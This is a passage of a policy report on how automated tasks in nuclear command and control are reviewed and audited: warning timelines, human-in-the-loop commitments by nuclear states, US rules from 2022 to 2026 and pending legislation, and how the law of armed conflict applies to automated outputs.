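# Human Review and Audit of Automated Tasks in Nuclear Command and Control

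## What does nuclear command and control do, and which of its tasks are automated?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, procedures and equipment through which a nuclear-armed state watches for attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order to its forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American network consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Computers have handled part of the work almost from the start. In the 1950s the United States linked its air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks. Today software detects launches, filters out false signals, tracks the readiness of forces and composes messages, and military planners want artificial intelligence to do more. People still decide whether to launch, but many automated steps lie between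 the sensor and that decision, and somebody has to check them, either as they happen or afterwards.

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists five functions that the Pentagon assigns to NC3. Situation monitoring gathers and assesses information about friendly and hostile forces. Planning prepares options for using the weapons. Decision-making covers consultation when leaders consider nuclear use. Force direction turns a decision into orders, including orders to stop, and force management keeps crews and weapons trained, supplied and ready. All five are subject to the "always/never" requirement that the weapons always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. A check that makes a mistaken launch less likely can also delay a launch that the president has ordered, so every proposal to add a human reviewer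 involves this tradeoff.

Far more is publicly known about the American system than about any other. India and Pakistan run smaller, more centralised systems close to their political capitals, and China has built its system without having to refit Cold War hardware.

### One warning, minute by minute

Official timings are secret, but Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, pieced together a public timeline. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) follows a Russian missile attack from launch to American retaliation. Two military commands handle most of the process. NORAD, which the United States and Canada run jointly, warns of attacks on North America. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) runs the nuclear forces.

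The timings below are Blair's. The description of the software comes partly from *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The last column shows the time left until minute 27, the earliest that warheads land in Blair's timeline.

| Minutes after launch | What machines do | What people do | Minutes left |
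|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust plume and transmit the data at once | Warning teams receive the data | 26 |
| 4 | Software characterises the threat from the sensor feeds | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence and brief their commanders | 23 |
| 4–9 | Secure links connect a conference | Officers notify the president and dial in advisers | 23–18 |
| 9–10 | Software lays out options and their consequences | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president and recommends a response | 18–17 |
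| 10–15 | Radars detect the missiles, and computers update the likely targets | Warning teams confirm the attack | 17–12 |
| 10–17 | The feeds keep updating | The president deliberates | 17–10 |
| 17–20 | Message software formats and transmits the order | The president names an option and proves identity with a code; Pentagon officers issue the order | 10–7 |
| 20–22 | Consoles carry the crews' commands to the missiles | Launch crews authenticate the order, set targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal | 7–5 |
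| 22–27 | Missiles leave their silos in a pre-programmed sequence | Nobody can call them back | 5–0 |

Software compares sensor data with preset criteria, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic path, and issues an alert without human approval when the data meet them. Warning teams then have about three minutes to report how confident they are in the alert. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress required, describes analysts who weigh the data against the international situation. An apparent attack is less credible in a period of calm than during a war.

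Another safeguard is dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a warning with what the Pentagon calls "two independent information sources using different physical principles". These are usually infrared satellites, which detect heat, and radar, which detects reflected radio pulses. Because the two work differently, sunlight glinting off a cloud, for example, should not cause a false warning from both.

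Public sources disagree about when this safeguard applies. Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert is triggered only after two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. That does not fit Blair's sequence, in which officers call the president on medium or high confidence between minutes 4 and 9, but radars detect nothing until minute 10 at the earliest. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) also writes that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Chambers and colleagues describe the two-sensor rule as a condition for assessing the threat as viable. The accounts could be compatible if the rule applies to the formal judgement that an attack is under way, and officers can call the president before making that judgement. If so, the analysts' judgement is the main check on a satellite warning for roughly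 the first ten minutes.

The coverage also has gaps. Hays notes that the United States has closed two radars that faced south, so satellites might be the only sensors to detect a missile on a southern path. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast to escape detection for their whole flight, in which case the system would issue no alert for a person to review.

The next step is a conference, which any senior official can convene. Many conferences end without the president joining, because the participants conclude that the warning was false. If the evidence grows stronger, the calls move from assessing the threat to co-ordinating a response, and then to overseeing the transmission of orders. When the process moves fastest, the president is briefed by voice or video link. Blair adds that the senior advisers on the line stay silent unless the president asks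 for their views, and that some have failed to connect in time in exercises and real events.

The president has whatever part of the half hour the other steps leave. Warheads begin landing at minute 27. Before then, the Pentagon needs about three minutes to record and send out the decision, the crews need two to act, and the land-based missiles need five to clear their silos. The president must therefore decide by about minute 17. The briefing ends at minute 10, which leaves about seven minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates two to three minutes at best. Neither number is official.

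Chambers and colleagues object to the idea of a countdown. In their account, advisers move back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options, a launch is one possible outcome but is never presumed, and a president can take as long as he or she likes. American missile submarines on patrol would survive a first strike, so the country could absorb the attack and respond later. This correction is fair, and it matters for crises that unfold over hours or days, when there is time to recheck the data more than once. But Chambers and colleagues also accept that the conference system must allow a quick decision when the land-based missiles are about to be destroyed. Any check that has to work in every case must therefore be fast enough for that decision.

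A launch order is about half the length of a tweet. It contains the chosen option, the launch time, codes that unlock the weapons and codes that prove the message is genuine. Crews compare the authentication codes with sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together. Blair recalls an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one, though he gives no date or details. The crews' check could catch a forged order but not a mistaken one, because a valid code is not evidence that the attack that prompted the order is real.

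### Fixed rules, machine learning and language models

"Automation" covers very different kinds of systems, and the kind determines what a reviewer can find. Most older systems follow fixed rules. A programmer sets a limit, and the system acts when a measurement crosses it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) places missile warning software in this group. The software identifies a launch and its trajectory by rule and passes the result to human operators for validation. Because the same input always gives the same output, an investigator can read the rule, replay the data and find out exactly why an alert fired. The rule may still be a bad one, in which case it will repeat the same error whenever it receives the same input.

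With machine learning, a system derives its rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Given years of maintenance records, it can learn which readings tend to precede a breakdown. People cannot easily read the rule learned by a large neural network (a program of many layered calculations, loosely modelled on the brain), so reviewers have to judge it by how well it does on test cases. They can use many real cases of equipment failure, but only simulations of a nuclear missile attack on the United States, because none has happened. A good score on those simulations is informative only to the extent that they resemble a real attack.

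A language model is a machine-learning system trained on huge quantities of text that writes text in response to requests. In a command centre, it might summarise intelligence reports or draft options. It can give different answers to the same question, and its fluent prose can mix sensor readings with guesses. Checking a summary against its source documents takes much of the time the summary was meant to save.

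In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner described the AI in NC3 as narrow tools for specific jobs, many of them built on conventional statistics and rules rather than language models. Security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify. The same primer classes expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, as predictable, but it also describes versions that improve with experience. A system that has changed since its last test needs to be tested again, even if it is classed as predictable.

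### Who can stop the machine

Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated step. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it acts unless a person intervenes. With the human *out* of the loop, it acts and nobody has the chance to approve or stop it.

The phrases make sense only when applied to one step at a time. Launch crews are in the loop, because the missiles don't launch until they act. A program that picked a path for a message while an operator watched, ready to override it, would have a human on the loop. The satellite alert at minute 1 has nobody in the loop: the data reach the warning centres before any person has looked at them. An official can truthfully say that American NC3 has a human in the loop even though several of its steps run without one. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s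 Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) paraphrases US officers at a 2025 symposium as wanting humans "in or at least on the loop". Having a human on the loop is a much weaker safeguard, because a person who can only interrupt has to notice the error first, and in time.

Human review and audit both catch errors, but at different times. In human review, a person examines a particular automated output before anyone acts on it, as the warning team does when it rates its confidence in a satellite detection by minute 4. An audit examines the system itself, its records and the people who run it, either on a schedule or after something has gone wrong. US law, for example, requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack. Review can stop a false alarm in progress. An audit is too slow for that, but it can find a fault that would cause many more.

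The best-known case of automation close to the launch decision is the Soviet system Perimeter, which Western writers nicknamed the Dead Hand. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. Its central hardware is well documented and consists of command rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders by radio to the missiles that survive. Cortino and Murphy note that the United States developed a similar rocket in 1961 to broadcast launch codes if its leaders could not. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

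How Perimeter decides is known publicly only from reports. The fullest come from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on it, and from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on him. By these accounts, the leadership switches the system on in a crisis. It then checks whether sensors have registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and whether the links to the high command have failed. If both are true, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who can fire the command rockets. Hoffman also reports that the Soviet Union considered and rejected a version with no officers. Press stories have claimed that today's system can run fully automatically, but no public evidence confirms this or rules it out.

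If Yarynich and Hoffman are right, Perimeter has human officers in the loop. They would be underground, cut off from their superiors, with little information beyond the system's output.

### Where AI stands in 2026

No US official has publicly proposed anything of that kind. Officers have instead asked for AI in the steps around the decision. At the symposium that TWZ covered, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict equipment failures, plan upgrades and spot trends in cybersecurity. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, had spoken of using it to process intelligence, keep track of the state of his forces and speed up planning. He said that if a president asked for a new option, he would like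 to come back with one in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

NORAD already uses a system called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. These data used to be kept in separate systems, and according to Mishra and Reiner, operators can now assess threats faster. Saltini and colleagues list other automated aids: software that tracks the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone having to ask, programs that present options to commanders, and programs that compose the launch message once a person has decided. They do not establish how much of this software uses machine learning, and composing a message in a fixed format hardly requires it.

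Decision support, automated work that informs a human decision, is further along than the other tasks proposed for automation. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues reported that the Air Force was leading work on a tool to show a president and his advisers the situation visually. By October 2024 Cotton was describing "AI-enabled, human-led" tools in development. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention AI, but in 2025 STRATCOM called it central to modernising NC3.

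Saltini and colleagues go further and think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated into nuclear command and control. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI has given cleared researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories access to its models, and that Anthropic has worked with the government to test its Claude model in the nuclear domain. This is weak support, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run the warning network or transmit launch orders, so a model used there may never be used in command and control.

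Outsiders do not know how NC3 currently uses learned models. Saltini and colleagues say they inferred some functions because so much of NC3 is secret. A system that carries nuclear warnings or orders normally has to pass a formal certification meant to ensure that it performs exactly as intended, but Hays notes that the directives governing this process are secret. He also warns that the military is deploying new satellite networks faster than anyone is answering the legal and technical questions, and that these networks may feed NC3 without being certified for it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public record which learned models contribute to the warning picture, how often they err, or whether the officer who reads their output can also see the raw data.

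### What reaches the president

At the same symposium, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told people not to worry about AI because a human, the president, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Governments have made similar promises. Even if the assurance is sincere, it covers only one step, the decision to use the weapon.

By minute 10 of Blair's timeline, the president has heard a level of confidence, a description of the attack, and a short list of responses with estimated deaths. A preset limit determined whether there was an alert at all. Software combined the sensor data and characterised the threat. Planners wrote most of the options long before, and a program may have arranged them. Officers examined some of this within minutes as it was passed up, and people under such pressure tend to accept a machine's output. The president can question the briefer but cannot check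 the rest. If the limit were different, or one option were missing from the list, the same president with the same authority might decide differently.

Neuman insisted on a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and he wanted that person to make sure the data were "exactly right". Yet he also argued that AI must choose the route for messages because a human operator, with signals going in a hundred directions and some of them compromised, could not tell which path was safe. An operator who cannot tell which path is safe can approve the machine's choice only by trusting it. Similarly, at any automated step before the president's decision, a person may sign off after the machine has in effect already determined what that person, and everyone later in the process, will see.

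## What have governments promised about human control, and which rules bind them?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Some of the promises cover only the decision to use a weapon, while others also cover the work that informs that decision, where much of the automation is. Very little of this is binding, and in June 2026 the United States withdrew the strictest rule it had published.

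The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, collects governments' statements about human control in its fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The United States, Russia and France made theirs in national reports to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the treaty's members hold about every five years. India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, made theirs elsewhere.

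| State | Where it made the commitment | Key wording | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information, decision and execution |
| France | Report to the NPT conference, 2026, recalling a joint paper of August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Information, decision and execution |
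| United Kingdom | The same joint paper, and a defence AI strategy of June 2022 | As France; also "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | Information, decision and execution |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
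| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, possibly including some short of use |
| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 (unofficial translation) | Human judgement to "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

### How much of the process each promise covers

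The narrow version of the promise goes back at least to January 2021, when a US commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on something close to it in November 2024. On Blair's timeline of a missile attack, this version covers the president's deliberation between minutes 10 and 17 and the choice of an option. A government could keep this promise while letting software judge whether an attack was under way, draw up the list of responses and transmit the order, with nobody checking any of it.

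The broad version of the promise dates from 2022, when the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. It covers the warning team's confidence rating at minute 4, the briefing that follows and the crews' work on the order. In 2024, a summit in South Korea on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) repeated the wording in its closing document, the *Blueprint for Action*. The fact sheet lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan as endorsing the blueprint, so Pakistan has endorsed a broader commitment than the one in its own statement.

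This is a much better promise, but nobody has defined "critical". The satellite alert at minute 1, for example, has no person in the loop. If the alert is critical to informing the president, the United States was already breaking its promise when it made it. If the alert isn't critical, because a warning team looks at it before anything else happens, then a government can exempt almost any automated step by pointing to a person later in the process. The second reading is probably the intended one, and it is reasonable for an alert. It works badly for software that discards data, because if a filter wrongly rejects a real signal, the next person never sees it.

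The term "in the loop" is similarly unclear when applied to programs that do not engage targets. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes, describes weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. It does not specify what a person working with a program that merges radar feeds or drafts options has to do. That person might be an analyst who goes back to the raw data, or an officer who forwards the result.

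Two rivals can agree to the narrow promise in one sentence, without either having to describe its warning network to the other. A state whose network already filters data automatically might not be able to make the broader promise honestly, and outsiders could not check it if it did. But the narrow promise rules out something that no government has publicly proposed, and it does not restrict the uses of AI that American officers have asked for.

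It is unclear how much human control Russia's wording requires. A "decisive" role for human judgement still allows machines to do a great deal, but the same report also promises strict oversight by the country's highest political and military leaders. Perimeter is hard to square with both promises. If Yarynich and Hoffman described it correctly, the judgement of the officers in the bunker would have been decisive, but the leaders' only oversight would have been to switch the system on beforehand.

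China's November 2025 white paper on arms control goes a little beyond the joint statement with Biden. It calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to remain under human control. Because this commitment refers to weapons, it does not cover early-warning satellites. Britain's 2022 strategy promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which openly allows for such use. India's phrase, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", could extend to raising the alert level or moving warheads, though the foreign secretary's quoted words do not make this clear.

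The Arms Control Association lists no commitment to human control by Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about who would launch them would be hard to reconcile with that policy. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not make clear whether "automatic" means that officers would carry out a plan agreed in advance or that a machine would launch the missiles.

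### What the international texts add

In its reply to UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint and held that the human decision-maker is responsible for using force. But it opposed putting popular terms such as "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

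The objection has some merit, as the trouble with "critical" and "in the loop" shows, but it also excludes the properties an auditor would need most. An auditor who cannot trace an output back to its data, or get an explanation of how the system produced it, can establish only that a person was there when it appeared. Pakistan, in its reply, supported "meaningful human control" over nuclear decisions and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. Both countries could truthfully say they favour human control and still fail to agree on how a treaty should word it.

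Nobody is close to drafting such a treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, there are no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference, which could have produced a common text, ended without consensus. The national reports therefore remain unilateral statements. The REAIM blueprint is a political document, so a government that departed from it would not break a treaty. Any rule with legal force must therefore come from national law or internal orders, and the American ones are the best documented.

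### American rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, which set out US nuclear policy. The review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Including termination was useful because failing to deliver an order to stop could be as disastrous as a mistaken order to start.

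A posture review states policy that the next administration can drop. The Trump administration has not written a replacement. *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no formal review and thought the policy of Trump's first term was very good. The review from that term, published in 2018, did not mention AI.

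Biden turned the promise into a rule on 24 October 2024. National Security Memorandum 25 set policy for AI across the national security agencies, and a framework released with it sorted some uses into categories. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reports that agencies had to follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact" uses, but could seek an annual waiver if the practices got in the way of critical operations. No waiver was available for prohibited uses, which included removing a human in the loop from "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

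This instruction to officials was the broad version of the promise. It left the same words undefined, and agencies largely monitored their own compliance. The American Civil Liberties Union complained that the policy as a whole imposed few substantive safeguards and lacked independent oversight. The framework also allowed intelligence reports based solely on AI output, provided the reader received sufficient warning. Whether such a report could go into a nuclear briefing would have depended on whether someone classed it as critical. Even so, the framework would have flatly prohibited officials from removing the last person from a warning or planning step, and no agency head could have waived that rule.

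Under Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, it is US policy that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use takes "positive human actions", and that AI "should not compromise" this principle. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, as opposed to not objecting. Requiring one is stronger than having a human on the loop. But the principle covers only execution, the stage after the president has decided, and not the warning or the list of options that come before it. "Should not" in a statement of policy is also a weak prohibition. The section's main value is that a president can't repeal it without Congress.

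The framework had no such protection. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). One of its clauses "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The clause does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" very likely includes it, because the 2024 memorandum had called for the framework and the White House had released the two together. The published text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons.

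NSPM-11 seems to have removed the nuclear ban along with everything else, and there is no sign that the ban was its target. The memorandum criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and pushes agencies to adopt AI faster. Weeks earlier, in its May report to the NPT conference, the same administration had promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". The United States also told the conference that it had held a voluntary side event to discuss the report. The two documents are consistent, since a government can follow a policy after deleting the rule that enforced it. But the promise now rests on a diplomatic report, which gives officials inside the system much weaker grounds for insisting on human control than the ban did.

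The wording of the promise has also changed slightly. The 2022 posture review required a human for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision. The May 2026 report drops "all actions critical to" and requires a human for "informing and executing" it. The Arms Control Association treats the new wording as a reaffirmation, and the drafters may well have meant it as one. Read strictly, though, the older text required a human for each critical step, whereas the newer text could allow a machine to write the briefing as long as a general read it aloud.

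NSPM-11's requirements are general. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test and validate it. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". For a weapons system or a warning network, that describes a human on the loop, so an agency could meet the standard and still let the system act before a human intervenes.

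The memorandum also required more detailed rules within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the government's most sensitive computers, and the White House budget office had to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. A classified annex and an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons were due by the same date. The public record does not make clear whether the committee and the budget office issued their policy. The annex could contain a new nuclear prohibition that binds officials with access to it, but people without access could not know whether it exists.

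Other decisions in 2026 point towards wider use of AI with fewer preset limits. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies that sell AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order was not about nuclear weapons, but it makes the content of the law more important, because a company that accepts those terms can object only to unlawful uses. With the framework gone, it is not obvious which published rule would make it unlawful to automate a step in nuclear warning or planning.

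### The ban before Congress

Several members of Congress have tried to put a prohibition into law. Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House proposed one in 2023. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill against using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says the launch decision should belong solely to the commander in chief. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed began the attempt that has come furthest when they introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June. Two days later the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that largely follows their text.

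The Coons-Reed bill forbids the Pentagon to use "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for the decision to initiate a nuclear launch, unless another statute allows it. The committee's version adds detonation. Because the ban covers autonomy as well as AI, it would apply to a simple fixed-rule device that fired when its sensors registered an explosion, even if nobody would call the device AI. The exceptions elsewhere in the bill, such as those for defensive weapons, do not apply to this clause.

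Both texts cover only the decision to launch or detonate, while the 2024 framework that Trump rescinded also covered actions critical to informing that decision. If Congress passed the committee's ban, it would not prevent the Pentagon from letting software rate the confidence of a warning or leave an option off the president's list.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June that went further and would have banned using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee did not take it up. Planners will probably have more targeting work soon. In August 2026 the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to revise its nuclear-use guidance to put more weight on tactical weapons and limited options. Limited options can require planners to match particular weapons to particular targets, possibly during a crisis, and General Cotton had already wanted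 AI to help produce a new option within minutes.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 5 June. According to Liang, it tells the Pentagon to update its own directive while taking into account many of the issues in the Senate text, but it is less detailed and defers more to the department. The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

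Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in July over the war in Iran, and the motion to take it up was withdrawn on 23 July, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. Staff from both chambers still began reconciling the two texts in September. In mid-November, lawyers at Holland & Knight wrote in The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) that they expected no floor vote before December but thought a law was still likely. The disputes they listed were about total spending, Iran and repair rights, not AI. Negotiators were still working on the compromise text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. At the start of December the nuclear clause was therefore not law, and negotiators could drop it without anyone having argued against it. If the bill is not enacted before the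 new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

### Which texts require someone to check

A ban on machine decisions keeps a person involved, but human review of a particular output and an audit of the system are separate requirements. None of the national commitments, nor the quoted REAIM commitment, expressly includes either one. The words "control" and "involvement" could describe carefully checking an output or merely signing off on it.

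Section 1638 comes closer to specifying what a person does, but it protects only an action. Two launch officers who turn their keys have taken positive human action without examining whether the warning behind the order was real. The rescinded framework's nuclear clause had the same limitation because it prohibited removing the person but did not specify the person's role.

NSPM-11 requires something like an audit. Its requirement for testing, evaluation, validation and verification applies across the national security agencies, so it covers Pentagon systems in nuclear command and control. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for these tests. Its public text does not state any condition, such as a change to the model or a false alarm, that obliges someone to test a nuclear warning program again.

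Under the Coons-Reed bill, a senior Pentagon official would have to verify a system before formal development and again before the military fields it, and each verification would lapse after three years. The official would also have to confirm that someone was monitoring for changes in the data or in how people used the system. The Pentagon's testing office would check later modifications. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version adds a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which the committee lists among the bill's main provisions on AI. The bill would be the first statute to require audits of American military AI on a fixed schedule. Software can change a lot in three years, however, and a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would also count as verified. An updated model might therefore be covered by its predecessor's approval, depending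 on how strictly the testing office treated the update.

It is also unclear how much of nuclear command and control the cycle would cover. The bill applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, and puts those whose failure would severely affect a mission in its higher risk level. Missile warning software would seem to qualify. But the bill's exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a program for merging sensor data is one. Many of the criteria concern engagements and risks to people who are not targets, so they make little sense for a warning display. The testing office may also lack the staff for the job, since the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to Liang.

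Even this bill does not require a person to examine each output before it is passed on. It calls for continuous and rigorous human oversight in its policy clause and requires personnel to consistently monitor deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons. But a person can monitor a system without approving each output, and the monitoring duty expressly applies to weapons, not warning software. The American warning team, which rates its confidence in each alert, already does more than any of these texts expressly require. A future administration could replace the team with software and one officer who passes the rating along, and still claim to have a human in the loop.

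## What does the law require of an automated step, and who answers for its errors?

None of the promises or American rules requires anyone to check an automated warning, but the older law of armed conflict applies to what people do with one. This law consists of treaties and long-standing state practice that limit how armed forces may fight. It regulates attacks and the people who plan, order and carry them out. It places no duties on software, so a program's error usually becomes a legal matter when a person acts on the output.

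Distinction, the most basic rule, allows attacks on military objectives but never on civilians. Proportionality forbids attacking even a military objective if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if the facts change. Applying these rules requires establishing what the target is, how many people live nearby and where the fallout will drift, and in nuclear planning a computer program may supply many of these facts.

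### Do these rules cover nuclear weapons?

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court's reply, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), is an advisory opinion and does not bind states. All fourteen judges agreed that any nuclear use should comply with the law of armed conflict. By eleven votes to three, they found no treaty or custom that bans the weapons altogether. They held by seven votes to seven, with the president's casting vote, that nuclear use would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. The court did not decide whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's survival at stake.

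Three of the seven judges who voted against the conclusion thought it too permissive and had also voted against the finding that no general ban exists, so the tie did not simply divide judges who wanted a ban from judges who didn't. The question the court left open matters for warning systems because a false alarm of a mass attack could convince a president that the country was in that circumstance.

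Russia, Britain and the United States all told the court that the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Law of War Considerations In Fielding Nuclear Forces*, repeats the American position. In *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, the legal scholars Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021) likewise apply the rules for conventional weapons to nuclear operations.

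The governments' objections concern one treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977, which sets out the three rules in detail. The United States signed it on the understanding that its rules would not regulate or prohibit nuclear weapons, and never ratified it. Britain and France joined later with similar declarations. Russia and China joined without such a declaration, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

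These declarations exempt less than they seem to. The court held that every state must follow the parts of the Protocol that restated existing customary law. Lawyers at STRATCOM have accepted that those parts include the ban on attacking civilians and the definition of a military objective. The declarations probably matter most for rules the Protocol added, such as its ban on severe and lasting damage to the natural environment.

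### What the lawyers check, and when

The best public evidence of how American officers apply this law is a set of ten documents, many of them old, that STRATCOM released in 2019. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) summarises them. A memorandum from the late 1990s cites a rule that legal advisers must review all operational plans, including preplanned targets, with "no exceptions for nuclear weapons". A 2018 briefing cites presidential guidance that the United States will not intentionally target civilians, and requires the military value of a target to be real and supported by intelligence.

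In another briefing, the lawyers instruct planners to treat an object as civilian if they doubt its military purpose. Software can easily undermine this rule by hiding the doubt. A program that classifies buildings as military or civilian may show only its best guess for each, so the planner cannot tell which labels are uncertain enough for the rule to apply.

A 2015 paper is about facilities whose only military contribution is the tax they pay. Before attacking one, an attacker has to use intelligence to establish who owns it, how it is linked to military operations and how much civilian harm to expect, among other things. If a language model answered those questions, a lawyer would still need time to read the sources behind each answer.

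*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study that draws on interviews with former STRATCOM commander Robert Kehler and former official Greg Weaver, reports that lawyers review new strike options before the president sees them, even when planners write them during a crisis. The crisis review is faster than usual and involves STRATCOM, the Defense Secretary's office and the Joint Staff. It is one reason planners cannot build a large new strike in the middle of a crisis.

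STRATCOM has worked for decades to shorten this process, and General Cotton wanted AI to shorten it further. If AI does, either the lawyers will have only minutes to review an option or a program will do part of their screening. Drafting an option faster is useful only if somebody can still check it, so any such tool should speed up drafting without reducing the time for legal review.

Blair's timeline of a missile attack has no separate legal step between the briefing and the order. Lawyers have already approved each preplanned option, based on assumptions about who would be near the target and why the United States would be striking. A false warning could make the assumed reason for striking wrong even though the plan itself had not changed.

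Much less is public about lawyers' work in other nuclear-armed states. Arms Control Wonk's *DOD Law of War Manual and Nukes* (2015) describes a meeting at which an American explained the legal limits on a president considering nuclear use. A French colleague laughed and said, "We would throw the lawyers out the room!" This is only one anecdote, and French law may be stricter than the remark suggests.

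### Does warning software need a weapons review?

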